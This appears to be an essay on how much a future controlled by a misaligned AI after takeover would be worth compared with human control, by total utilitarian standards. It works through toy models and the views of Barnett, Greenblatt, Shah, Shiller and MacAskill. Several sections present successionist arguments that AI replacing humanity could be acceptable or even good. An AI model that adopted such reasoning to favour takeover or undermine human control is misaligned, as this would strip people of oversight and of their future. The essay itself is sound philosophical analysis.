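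It also matters whether the AIs would want to be numerous. Barnett suggested that they might care more about reproduction than humans, who seem to prefer a small, rich population to a large, poor one. Shah found the opposite more convincing, because a large majority of humans have at least one child and an AI might not want any. Greenblatt thought the answer depended on complicated details of what AIs would prefer, and that under current training methods they would probably care more about outcomes in the world than about their own experiences. Such an AI might build a great deal without wanting a population of any size.

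### "Unclear" and "plausibly approximately neutral"

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett describes the total utilitarian's main aim as a cosmos filled with numerous happy beings. He concludes that the value of alignment is "unclear" and "plausibly approximately neutral" for someone with this aim. This is a weaker claim than that AI futures are as good as human ones, because one could be far better without our being able to tell which. In the discussion, he put the probability that alignment work is harmful on this view at more than 30%, and perhaps more than 40%.

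Shah thought AIs would be less utilitarian than humans on average, though he admitted that the argument for this might be weak in absolute terms. Barnett responded that if he was at 50% and Shah at 60%, they were not far apart.

But *r* depends on how much the AI's future might be worth, as well as on the probabilities. Let the human future be worth 1, and suppose there is a 60% chance that the AI's future would be worth only 1/100. If the AI's future would otherwise be worth 1, *r* is about 0.41, and a takeover loses more than half of the expected value. If it would otherwise be worth 100, *r* is about 40, and a takeover is a huge gain. So two people who agree on the 60% can still disagree about whether a utilitarian should fear a takeover. Barnett mostly discusses whether AIs could be at least as utilitarian as humans, and says much less about how large the difference would be in either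 direction.

The conclusion also depends on which AIs Barnett has in mind. Later in April 2024, in a post on *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he wrote that he views unaligned AIs "as having comparable moral value to humans". This is mainly a claim about how much the AIs themselves matter rather than what they would do with a galaxy. In the same post, he said he expects unaligned AIs to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, because no single AI is likely to be strong enough to overthrow governments. He also applies his argument to AIs that replace humanity altogether. But part of his optimism comes from picturing AIs as docile employees, and an AI that had seized power would not fit that description.

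Barnett still supports alignment work for the sake of people alive now. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he grants that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay by arguing that AIs would not be conscious or would cause immense suffering. He objects that the usual case relies instead on favouring the human species.

### The next generation

Shah explained his own preference for human control with a toy model. It has a million possible moral values, of which humans hold 1,000, including Shah's, with equal weight on each. An aligned AI gives Shah's values a weight of 1/1,000. A misaligned AI draws its own 1,000 values at random from the million. Shah's values have a 1/1,000 chance of being among them and would then get a weight of 1/1,000, so their expected weight is one in a million. Human control therefore comes out a thousand times better, and the calculation is the same for a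 utilitarian who puts utilitarianism in place of Shah's values.

Barnett asked whether Shah felt the same way about future humans. Unless ageing is cured, everyone alive today will die, and people whose values we don't know will inherit the world. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force five hundred years ago, so it may be fragile, and our descendants may drop it. Barnett argued that if replacing our values with unknown ones is such a loss, a utilitarian should worry about her grandchildren's values almost as much as about those of an unaligned AI.

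Shah accepted part of this. He would think it very bad if future people came to believe that the only glory was in war and could impose that belief on the reachable universe. But he expected his values to correlate more strongly with those of future humans than with those of unaligned AIs, because he shares much more background with the humans. This doesn't require moral values to be innate, since some values may suit many different human cultures but not a culture of AIs. He was also fairly relaxed about genetically engineered humans and human minds running on computers, because he expected the correlation to remain high there too.

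Barnett replied that an impartial utilitarian judges a future by how much welfare it contains, not by how closely its values resemble those of present humans. A world could change a great deal by the standards of people now alive without becoming worse by utilitarian standards. This is a fair point against anyone who simply wants the future to agree with them. It has less force if, as Shah thinks, the traits that make humans alike also make some of them utilitarians. In that case each new generation, born with the capacity for pleasure, pain and empathy, can arrive at utilitarianism even if its parents never heard of it.

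The history Barnett cites fits this fairly well. Utilitarianism appeared in cultures that had lacked it, which suggests that humans can rediscover it. An AI might instead adopt it from the arguments in its training data. But an AI could understand an argument for creating happy beings without being persuaded by it, and nobody yet knows how often AIs would be persuaded.

### Other people who welcome AI successors

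Journalists and critics now call people who think AIs should inherit the world from us "successionists". AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an article hostile to successionism, separates utilitarian successionists, who want as much wellbeing as possible, from accelerationists, who want more intelligence, complexity and energy use. It cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs will be morally superior, and about 5% because they think AIs will be fitter to survive. These estimates are Critch's own guesses, and a person can think AIs would be morally superior without being a utilitarian.

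The economist Robin Hanson bases his case on evolution. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He also argues that future AIs are literally our descendants. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he says, a thing's descendants are the similar things it causes to exist, with or without DNA, so a novelist's imitators count. He thinks AIs deserve more indulgence than most descendants because they are inheriting nearly everything they can from human culture.

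Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging include those that inherit many of our features and are likely to spread widely. Welfare plays no part in his argument, and an AI could meet both conditions without feeling anything. The argument matters to a utilitarian only if the features that AIs inherit include whatever leads some humans to create good lives.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, has called succession to AI inevitable and said that we should not resist it, even though the machines may "displace us from existence", as Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him. Being inevitable wouldn't make succession good, but Sutton comes closer to a claim about value in a remark quoted by AI Frontiers, which counts him among the accelerationists. He says there that human extinction would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back from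 being the best it could be. A utilitarian could agree if the best universe is the one with the most welfare, but Sutton doesn't explain in the remark what makes a universe best.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build what he calls a worthy successor, an AI so capable and wise that we would gladly let it decide the future of life in our place. He held a symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. When a former member of Congress told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella called him brave and said that most people in the room disagreed, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*. Faggella also interviews thinkers about which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future, in a series for The Trajectory that has reached thirty instalments.

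Faggella's grounds don't seem to be utilitarian either. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, describes them as a duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside, based on what Faggella calls "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean roughly the spark of life. Because Faggella wants a worthy successor, he must think some successors would be unworthy, so his position doesn't support whichever AI happens to seize power.

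Some people want posthumans to replace our biological species but reject AI successionism. As Torres (2026) notes in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, they hope to become the posthumans themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers. If people chose this freely, it would be a form of human control.

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, comes closest to a utilitarian argument. Shiller argues that people now alive ought to make a comparatively small sacrifice if it would make later lives much better, whichever beings live those lives. He supports this principle with a comparison to climate change. Most people think it wrong to enrich ourselves by warming the planet, even though many of the people who will suffer from it would never have been born otherwise. If we must not make the future worse for our own benefit, he sees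 no good reason to deny that we should make it better when the sacrifice is small.

He then assumes that we will be able to design artificial minds with any morally relevant trait that natural minds have. These artificial minds could fall in love and write novels, without growing old or being cruel to each other. They might also need far less land and energy than humans. He concludes that once such lives are possible, the good and decent thing would be to let humanity die out and give its resources to the artificial minds. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation would have fewer children, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company.

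One objection is that medicine could improve humans instead. Shiller replies that evolution did not make our bodies easy to repair, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. If we value humans for the diversity they add, he thinks a few small communities would be enough. He doesn't commit to total utilitarianism, and leaves open whether our duty to the future is to increase the total welfare in it or to make whoever exists as well off as possible. He accepts that sceptics may take his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

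A total utilitarian could accept every step of this argument and still want to prevent an AI takeover. The successors Shiller describes have good lives because people designed them to, so a world they inherited would count as human-controlled. A misaligned AI that seized power first would have no particular reason to create them.

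## The case that human control is worth much more

Barnett mostly compares humans and AIs as groups. He looks at what a typical household buys and what most people think about wilderness, then asks whether AIs would do any worse. Greenblatt thinks these comparisons are largely irrelevant. If nearly all the value comes from a few people who try to create as much of it as possible, then what everyone else does with their galaxies hardly affects *H*. The same is true of AIs and *A*.

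### The altruistic minority

Greenblatt set out this view in 2024, in comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He offered them as quick notes on what the essay had missed, not as a full case for human control, so the argument has gaps.

He holds that if the future contains a lot of some specific good thing, that will mainly be because somebody tried to make it. He expects only a tiny fraction of all computation to go to running the economy, and only part of that fraction to matter morally. Let *x* be the share of resources that humans would devote to creating value on purpose, and *y* the share that an AI would. Let *q* be how much value the AI's efforts produce per unit of resources, compared with the humans' efforts. If incidental value is negligible, then

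*r* ≈ *qy*/*x*

Greenblatt told Barnett that arguments about selfishness count equally against humans and AIs, and so cancel. In the formula, they cancel only if humans and the AI are about equally selfish. If both spend 99% of their resources on themselves, *x* and *y* are both 1% and *r* equals *q*, and the same is true if both spend half. Household budgets are evidence about *x*, which they suggest is small, but not about *y*. If *y* is zero, *r* is zero even when *x* is only a thousandth.

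Barnett disputes that selfish consumption would add so little. Greenblatt replies that selfish agents have no reason to create anyone else, but this argument is stronger when applied to ten billion humans than to an AI that runs in many copies.

Greenblatt also doesn't expect *x* to stay small. He guessed that under human control, more than half of all intergalactic computing resources would go to whatever people chose after careful and altruistic reflection. He argued that humans naturally reflect and grow smarter. People who don't reflect probably won't want vast amounts of computation, he wrote, so people who do reflect could end up with most of it. He also noted that the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they call altruism. He expects human preferences to change far more in the next 10 million years than they did in the last 2,000, which would make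 today's spending a poor guide to future spending.

Much of this is optimistic, because becoming smarter doesn't by itself make a person altruistic, and people might not get the time to reflect. Greenblatt himself says a race to launch space probes could be a problem, because it could favour people who leave at once over people who want to think first.

### Why thoughtful humans might agree with one another

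A large *x* is useful to a utilitarian only if reflective people want something she would also value. Greenblatt expects "substantial convergence among morally thoughtful humans" towards his own roughly utilitarian views, and notably less between himself and AIs. He thinks people who reflect for a very long time will often reach similar conclusions because they have similar brains and upbringings.

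He described how he became a utilitarian. Evolution shaped people to look after themselves, their families and their tribes. Someone who cares about her tribe's experiences may come to feel that stopping there is arbitrary, and extend her concern to everyone.

He doubts that AI training contains anything like this path. An AI might learn to look good to its trainers while developing bizarre goals, or pick up narrow habits from the commercial tasks it practises. He also argued that evolution had to pass human drives through a small genome, which may have favoured simple, adaptable ones such as empathy. Training can give an AI much more specific drives. Greenblatt said his list of reasons was not very strong, but that together they were enough to convince him.

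Barnett replied to most of these arguments. He said that humans also learn to look good when adults tell them to be nice. Evolution selected people for something quite different from utilitarianism, he argued. Developers would presumably train early AIs to provide something like value to consumers, which he thought was closer to utilitarianism. When he talked to GPT-4, it seemed to him far more altruistic than most humans.

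The observation about GPT-4 is weak evidence about the AI in this comparison. As another commenter pointed out, developers will also train AIs not to disempower humanity, so if an AI disempowers humanity anyway, its developers evidently had limited control over its values. Barnett's point about evolution is better. Natural selection produced some utilitarians without being directed at that, so a process can have good unintended by-products. But humans are our only example, and we are judging the by-products by values that the same process gave us.

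Barnett also asked why being human should be the category that matters. Greenblatt is human, but he is also an intelligent being and a being trained on 21st-century culture, and that last category includes near-future AIs but not people of the 12th century. Greenblatt answered that other humans currently seem much closer to him in values than GPT-4 before its developers trained it to be an assistant. He added that he shares far more with other humans in how he learned and what he learned from. He declined to work the argument out in detail, saying that his views rested on a diffuse set of intuitions.

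If reflective humans would converge because some moral arguments are good, a reflective AI might follow the same arguments. If they would converge because they have similar brains, the AI would probably end up elsewhere, but there is also less reason to expect the humans to become utilitarians. They might all conclude that the best use of a galaxy is to leave it alone. Greenblatt can accept this, because he ultimately cares about what he would endorse on reflection, and he says he cares less about any of his preferences that other thoughtful people wouldn't share. For a strict total utilitarian, though, agreement among humans is good only if they agree on creating welfare.

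A preference utilitarian might object that none of this matters, since she is happy for any being to get what it wants. Greenblatt later replied to someone with this view that agents who try to satisfy as many preferences as possible may do far better, by that person's standard, than agents who pursue arbitrary preferences of their own. He admitted that his reply depends on speculative details of the distant future, but thought the objection did too.

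### Where utilitarian values come from

In Shah's toy model, humans give utilitarianism a weight of 1/1,000, and an AI draws its values at random from a million possibilities. The AI's expected weight on utilitarianism is one in a million, however many values it draws. If it draws *S* values and weights them equally, it has an *S*/1,000,000 chance of including utilitarianism, which would then get a weight of 1/*S*. An AI with very few values will probably not include utilitarianism, but would give it a large weight if it did.

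The factor of 1,000 comes entirely from the assumption of a random draw, which Barnett rejects. He thinks "try to create lots of good conscious experiences" is a fairly simple instruction and that many kinds of intelligent beings would come across it if they were conscious themselves.

Barnett defended this by comparing AIs to hypothetical human minds running on computers. Some of those minds would be utilitarians, for the same reasons that some biological humans are, and hardly anyone would expect their future to be worth much less than ours. He says the same reasoning applies to AIs unless someone can point to a difference that makes them less likely to be utilitarians, and he has found the suggestions so far unconvincing.

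Shah argues that an AI might not feel pleasure, pain or empathy, whereas a human mind running on a computer presumably would. Pleasure and pain seem important to how humans learn. When developers train a current AI, an algorithm adjusts the system according to a score, but the system doesn't receive the score as an input, so Shah doubts that it could experience the score as pleasant or painful. He thinks empathy, in the sense of sharing other beings' emotions, is a specific and complicated trait, and that we should expect an AI to lack such traits unless there is a particular reason for it to have them.

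He had built the random-draw model to show why someone with a given set of values should dislike drawing new ones, and he agreed that it doesn't capture his view of how contingent utilitarianism is. He thought it quite plausible that humans were always likely to come up with utilitarianism. He was unsure about AIs, but leaned towards thinking they were less likely to.

We can replace the random draw with a number, *p*, the chance that the AI's values include utilitarianism. If the AI would give utilitarianism the same weight as humans do, *r* equals *p*. The last column of the table shows the result if the AI would give it ten times that weight.

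| Chance that the AI's values include utilitarianism | *r* with the same weight as humans | *r* with ten times the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.9 | 9 |

The last column is possible only if humans devote little to utilitarian aims. If they devoted 3% of their resources, an AI could devote up to 33 times as much, and *r* could reach 1 even if *p* were only 3%. If Greenblatt is right that reflective altruists would direct more than half, an AI could at best double that, so *r* could not reach 1 unless *p* were above one half. His optimism about reflection therefore supports human control both by making *H* larger and by limiting how much better than *H* a lucky draw could be.

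Nobody knows whether Shah or Barnett is right about where utilitarian values come from, and this uncertainty keeps *r* from being tiny. Suppose *p* is 1 in 1,000 if utilitarianism depends on empathy and felt pleasure, and 9 in 10 if it is a simple idea that most minds would reach. Someone who thinks the two theories equally likely should put *r* at about 0.45. At 90% confidence in the first theory, *r* is still about 0.09, and at 99% it is about 0.01. Only someone almost certain that the simple-idea theory is wrong can accept the toy model's answer of a thousandth. Someone who just finds Shah more convincing should conclude that a future controlled by a misaligned AI is worth several times less than one controlled by humans, or perhaps ten times less.

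These figures are based on the assumption that *q* is 1, meaning that a utilitarian AI would create welfare as efficiently as a utilitarian human. This assumption is easiest to believe on a hedonistic view of welfare. The commenter who raised the point about training thought that AIs would be even less likely to adopt an objective-list theory, because lists of goods such as friendship and knowledge seem particular to humans.

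### Greenblatt's numbers

In a 2024 LessWrong thread, someone who worked on alignment asked colleagues whether a world with aligned AI would really be better by their own values. Greenblatt guessed that, compared with a future he personally controlled, human control "only loses like 1/3 of the value", while control by a misaligned AI would be worth "more like 1/9 of the value". He left out any gains from trade with other civilisations and called the numbers "incredibly unconfident".

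The wording is ambiguous. Read literally, human control loses a third of the value and keeps two thirds, while AI control is worth a ninth, so human control is six times as good. But Greenblatt may have meant that human control is worth a third, which would make it three times as good. In another exchange with Barnett, he estimated that human control was perhaps four times as good as AI control, and that his own control would be maybe three times as good as human control. If his own control is worth 1, human control is then worth 1/3 and AI control 1/12, which fits the second reading better. These estimates put *r* between about 0.17 and 0.33.

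Asked why he thought an AI future had positive value at all, Greenblatt said that he mostly expected an AI's own goals to produce approximately no value, with some chance of some value. His figures are therefore averages, and don't mean that he expects a mediocre AI future. If one AI in nine created a future as good as his own and the other eight created nothing, the average would be the same as if each of the nine achieved a ninth of that value.

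His estimates also rely heavily on human convergence. He guessed at a 100-fold gap between two agents maximising good experiences. If that gap were typical of pairs of reflective humans, human control would be worth about a hundredth as much as his own control, not a third or two thirds. He must therefore think that reflection would bring most of the relevant people fairly close to his values. In the thread, he guessed that his values on reflection were similar to those of many other humans, especially those who want vast amounts of computation.

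Another participant in the thread thought the expected value of AI control was negative, partly because he gave extra moral weight to suffering. Greenblatt guessed that the worst possible use of a unit of computation might be five times as bad as the best use is good. If so, and if there were a 1 in 9 chance of the best use, a chance of about 2% that the AI would fill the universe with the worst kind of suffering would bring the expected value to zero. Greenblatt saw no strong reason for an AI to want such suffering, and he thought that suffering caused as a by-product would be far less intense.

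### Whether value is fragile

Others have argued for a much larger gap. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that value is fragile. Human values have many parts, and he claimed that losing any one of several of them could leave a future almost worthless. An agent with every human value except a dislike of boredom might work out what the single best experience is and replay it forever. An agent that lacked only concern for conscious experience might fill the galaxies with scientific discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy.

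A hedonistic utilitarian would regard the second future as a total loss, but the first might be close to ideal, since it contains the best experience as many times as the universe allows. Yudkowsky was defending the full complexity of human values, whereas a hedonist needs the AI only to care about conscious experience, to prefer pleasant experience to unpleasant, and to want a lot of it. An AI may still be unlikely to end up with all three by accident, but it doesn't also have to value novelty, justice and humor. Fragility is therefore a better argument for *r* near zero on an objective-list view than on a hedonistic one.

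In 2022, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, compared four kinds of future: humans build a superintelligence that pursues what they would ideally want, an alien civilisation does the same, humans never build superintelligence, or humans build a misaligned one. He estimated how likely each was to lead to outcomes ranging from a "Strong Utopia" to a strong dystopia, but warned that the numbers were unstable and off-the-cuff. He ranked humans with a well-aimed superintelligence highest and the misaligned superintelligence lowest. He also thought it would be a serious mistake for humanity to give up on superintelligence permanently.

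Soares prefers aliens to a misaligned AI, although they are no more human than it is. This is relevant to Barnett's argument because he suspects that people who fear misaligned AI are simply favouring their own species. Soares prefers the aliens because they evolved among others of their kind, and so may have come to care about things we would recognise as good. His reasoning resembles Shah's explanation of why some humans are utilitarians, and it has the same weakness, since we have seen only one technological species evolve.

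In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training won't give an AI the goals its trainers intend. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and one result is people who like sweet things so much that they invented sucralose, which has almost no food value. No one could easily have predicted sucralose from the pressure to reproduce. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to relate to its training in similarly strange ways, and they think hardly any such goals would be best served by a world of happy, free people.

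Even if they are right about that, an AI with no use for happy people might still have a use for happy minds of some other kind. The argument that strange goals would lead to a nearly worthless future also assumes that the AI wouldn't care about other minds and wouldn't create much welfare by accident. The post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* addresses the first assumption. In the discussion of the post, one contributor traced human kindness towards other beings partly to contingent facts, such as the history of religion. Another said he might pay $5 for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. He cared about the fish, but what he wanted for them reflected human values. An AI that cared about other minds might likewise want something for them that reflected its own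 peculiar values, which is a reason to expect a low *q* even from a kind AI.

Christiano's comparison of AI successors to an automated PepsiCo concerns the second assumption. The people in a company have ordinary human kindness, but what the company does depends largely on what makes money. Training might shape an AI in a similar way, by rewarding results. If so, any value in a future it controlled would be incidental. That future would be worthless only if incidental value is scarce, as Greenblatt believes and Barnett doubts. Christiano thought some unaligned AIs might still make good successors.

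Carlsmith has argued that if small differences in values are enough to ruin a future, differences between people might ruin it too. Suppose most humans, even after reflection, would create futures worth a thousandth of what is possible, and an AI would create one worth a ten-thousandth. Value is then extremely fragile, but *r* is 0.1. For *r* to be close to zero, value has to survive the differences between humans but not those between humans and AIs. Greenblatt rejects the degree of fragility he associates with MIRI. He thinks a relatively large range of values leads to good futures, and that small differences within that range aren't that bad.

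### What depends on the size of the gap

Yudkowsky and Soares's views imply that a future controlled by a misaligned AI would be worth close to nothing, at least by the standard of human values as a whole. Shah's random draw would imply the same if taken literally, but Shah doesn't take it literally. His actual arguments, like Greenblatt's, support the view that a future controlled by humans would be worth several times as much as one controlled by a misaligned AI. Christiano's comparison is compatible with either conclusion.

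The disagreement over *r* matters fairly little to someone deciding whether to work on preventing a takeover. A takeover loses (1 − *r*)*H*, which is 75% of *H* if *r* is a quarter and practically all of it if *r* is a thousandth. The loss would be about as large if the AI let some humans live. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thinks a takeover would be very bad even if nearly everyone survived it, mostly because humanity would have lost the vast majority of the resources.

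The size of the gap matters much more to someone who thinks an AI may take over anyway and wants to improve its values. Suppose there is a 10% chance of takeover, and a research project could double the value of the resulting future. The project adds 2.5% of *H* if *r* is a quarter, but 0.01%, or 250 times less, if *r* is a thousandth. Greenblatt thinks shaping the preferences of AIs that will seize power could be extremely valuable for a utilitarian, though less so than keeping humans in control.

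## The case that human control would also fall far short

Barnett and Greenblatt compare human control with AI control, but MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly compare it with the best future humans could achieve, and they expect it to fall far short. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it might be. He later moved closer to 10% and then settled on 5% to 10%, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Moorhouse. These percentages are estimates of *H* relative to the best feasible future, not estimates of *r*.

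### How a pleasant future could lose most of its value

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, describe a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion wonderfully happy people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, there are no wars, and hardly any animals or digital minds suffer. Most people would gladly accept this future. But on Bostrom's estimate, the Virgo Supercluster alone could support 10²³ biological humans, a trillion times as many, so a total utilitarian would think common-sense utopia wasted nearly all the value the future could have had.

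A civilisation that settled every galaxy could still make a mistake that lost most of the value it could have achieved. Its inhabitants might be content and never notice the loss. People might own digital minds as they now own software, and leave them much less happy than they could have been. They might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs. They might also use their resources too early. Waiting hundreds of billions of years for the universe to cool could vastly increase the computation available, but people who discounted the future by even a billionth a year would not think it worth waiting.

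Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may behave like a product of several factors. For a total utilitarian, the factors might be the share of galaxies people settle, the share of resources they devote to welfare, how efficiently their minds turn energy into experience, how good the experiences are, and how much of the available energy they save from waste. If a civilisation scores 50% on all five, it achieves 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of what was possible. If it scores 100% on four and 3% on the fifth, it also achieves 3%.

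They also consider the case where each of the five scores is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The average value is again about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the alternatives is worth only 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them is worth about 0.48. The same assumptions imply a median below 0.01.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the five scores are independent. They may not be, since a civilisation wise enough to treat its digital minds well may also be wise enough to be patient. If the scores always rose and fell together, the average value would be about 0.17. About 13% of futures would be worth more than 0.5, compared with fewer than one in a thousand if the scores are independent. The true figures are probably somewhere in between, and nobody knows how many factors there are.

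How far a future falls short also depends on the moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it is worth at least half as much as the best feasible one. They call a view fussy if it implies that mostly-great futures would be very rare (less than 1%, say) as long as people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome. Some bounded views are easier to satisfy, but linear views such as total utilitarianism are fussy because they require people to put nearly all resources to a very specific use. A total utilitarian therefore can't expect people to reach a mostly-great future unless some of them aim for it.

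### Whether people would come to share an aim

People in the future may have far better ways to work out what to aim for. With superintelligent advisers, they could settle factual disputes, find errors in their reasoning, and simulate what they would think after millions of years of reflection. Whether they would then reach the same conclusions depends partly on what morality is.

If moral realism is true, there are facts about what is good that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and careful reasoners might all discover them. But the correct view might strike most people as strange, and they might not want to act on it. Some philosophers hold that believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If they are right, people who suspected that morality would require them to give up their galaxies could still refuse to listen to the arguments, much as people now avoid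 lectures about giving to charity. Other philosophers hold that a person can sincerely believe an act is wrong and not care, in which case everyone might learn the moral facts without changing how they act.

Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. The Forethought essay concentrates on subjectivism, the view that the best outcome for each person to pursue depends on what that person prefers, or would prefer after ideal reflection. Motivation is then less of a problem, but people have little reason to agree. Even two people who both become classical utilitarians have to decide what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast number of possible experiences is best, including many that no human has ever had. They may also reflect differently, for instance by giving different weight to their first intuitions. Small differences can grow as they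 reflect further, just as two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

This is a serious challenge to Greenblatt's expectation that thoughtful humans would largely converge. But it assumes that value falls steeply as outcomes move away from what each person thinks is best. If the two utilitarians each thought the other's favourite experience was 90% as good as their own, rough agreement would be enough. Greenblatt can't easily rely on this, though, because he himself guesses that there is a hundredfold gap.

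Even if reflection doesn't help, wealth might, because someone who already has everything she wants for herself may spend the rest of her galaxies on others. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that most resources will go to whichever preferences are slowest to satiate, but point out that these may be selfish. A man might want 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000, or simply want to collect galaxies. Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. This is some evidence against Greenblatt's claim that the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to altruism. It is weaker evidence about people a million times richer, who would have more than they could now think of spending on themselves.

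People could also produce a lot of value without aiming at it. If people who have a good experience recognise how good it is, selfish people might seek out the same experiences a utilitarian would want for them. But they would have no reason to create other people to have those experiences too. And if the best experiences are too alien for a human mind, selfish people could not have them without becoming someone else.

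### Whether an AI would reach the same conclusions

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three possibilities: hardly anyone converges with anyone else, even under good conditions; humans converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens; or a fairly large fraction of humans, AIs and aliens all converge.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it has become less plausible that only humans would converge with each other, an assumption common among people who favour human control. They reason that shared human preferences are too vague to lead different people to the same very specific target. If people do reach it, something else must lead them there, such as an argument much stronger than its rivals or something in the nature of good experiences that reveals their value. Either could also influence an AI. They also note that a society run by AIs could reach a near-best future if the AIs converged on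 the right moral view and were motivated to act on it.

They don't apply this to the comparison between human control and AI takeover, but it affects *r*. Suppose there is a 40% chance that almost nobody converges, a 20% chance that only humans do, and a 40% chance that humans and AIs both do. Suppose also that human control is worth 0.1 if humans converge and roughly nothing otherwise. If AIs would converge too, suppose the AI that took over has an even chance of acting on the conclusion, so its future is worth 0.05 on average. Then *H* is 0.06, *A* is 0.02, and *r* is one third. Ruling out the case where only humans converge raises *r* to one half. The chance that nobody converges doesn't affect *r* here, because that case adds almost nothing to *H* or *A*.

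The even chance is probably too high. An AI could learn every moral fact and still not be motivated by them, and one that had just overpowered humanity would already have shown little concern for the moral views most humans hold. If learning what is good requires having good experiences, an AI without experiences couldn't learn it.

### How trade could help

Even if most people never care about the total amount of welfare, they may be willing to let others have most of the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a world where most people want something like common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians. If the majority keep the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other accessible galaxies, each group gets nearly everything it wants. They think this sort of compromise is the most likely way for humanity to reach a mostly-great future.

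Greenblatt gave a similar example in his exchange with Barnett, in which 10% of people, weighted by their resources, want to use vast amounts of computation for altruistic ends, and the other 90% mainly want status. The status-seekers might compete for land on Earth or for the best-looking stars, neither of which provides much computation. They would bid up the price of these enormously, and the altruists could buy nearly all the computation cheaply. Greenblatt admitted that computation could itself become a status good, but he thought this unlikely unless people reflected a great deal, in which case he also expected more altruism.

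The result changes if some people want ever more resources for another purpose. The table is based on the assumptions that each group starts with resources in proportion to its size, that the easily satisfied sell almost everything, and that the remaining buyers can afford equal amounts.

| Altruists who want computation | People who are easily satisfied | People who want ever more for something else | Computation the altruists end up with |
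|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0% | nearly all |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | about half |
| 10% | 45% | 45% | about 18% |
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 10% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the third column to include many people. Reflection may lead many people to adopt linear views, and enormous wealth may leave them with only their most insatiable wants. In the Forethought essay, they roughly guess that the relevant altruistic preferences will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences of any kind as among people overall. If that is right, trade multiplies the altruists' share by about ten. Altruists would get everything if they were one person in ten, as in Greenblatt's example, but only 1% if they were one in a thousand.

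People with linear views can still gain from trade if the same resources can serve both of their aims. A hedonist and someone who values wisdom could jointly create minds that are both blissful and wise. But people with very similar views may have less to offer each other. Two people who worship different gods can't combine their worship, though either could trade with an environmentalist who wants something else. Two hedonists who disagree about the best experience would probably have the same problem as the worshippers, which makes trade less likely to make up for incomplete convergence among utilitarians.

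Trade also needs the right institutions. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make contracts easier to enforce and deals much easier to negotiate, but a majority could still ban what a minority valued most. If a small group held all the power, it might not include anyone with the right aims.

### Threats

People who can bargain can also make threats. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his galaxies. If he agrees, he has fewer resources for the things he values, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. By Bob's values, both outcomes are worse than if Alice had never existed.

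The damage could be severe even if people rarely carried out their threats. MacAskill estimates in draft work that, taking moral uncertainty into account, bad things such as suffering should count for about 4 to 10 times as much as good things such as happiness. If they count for 10 times as much, and a unit of resources can produce as much suffering as happiness, a civilisation that spent 5% of its resources on carrying out threats and used the other 95% perfectly would achieve only 45% of the possible value. The future would be no better than extinction if the share spent on threats reached about 9%, or 20% if bad things count for 4 times as much.

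Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't investigated threats in depth. Little has been written publicly about them, partly because publicising the subject could make threats more likely. They recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. But they think that on linear views, human civilisation would probably fall short of a mostly-great future even if nobody made any threats, because trade alone wouldn't give the people with the right aims enough of the resources.

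Threats could reduce *H* without reducing *A*, because a single AI with unchallenged control would have no rival nearby to extort it. Nobody has worked out this argument in the papers, and it would not hold if several AIs shared power and threatened one another.

### Trade after an AI takeover

Greenblatt's altruists can buy computation because they own something to pay with. Humans who survived a takeover might own nothing that the AI couldn't simply take. After a takeover by one AI, the compromise would therefore have to happen mostly inside the AI, between its own values. (Trade with distant civilisations is a separate possibility.)

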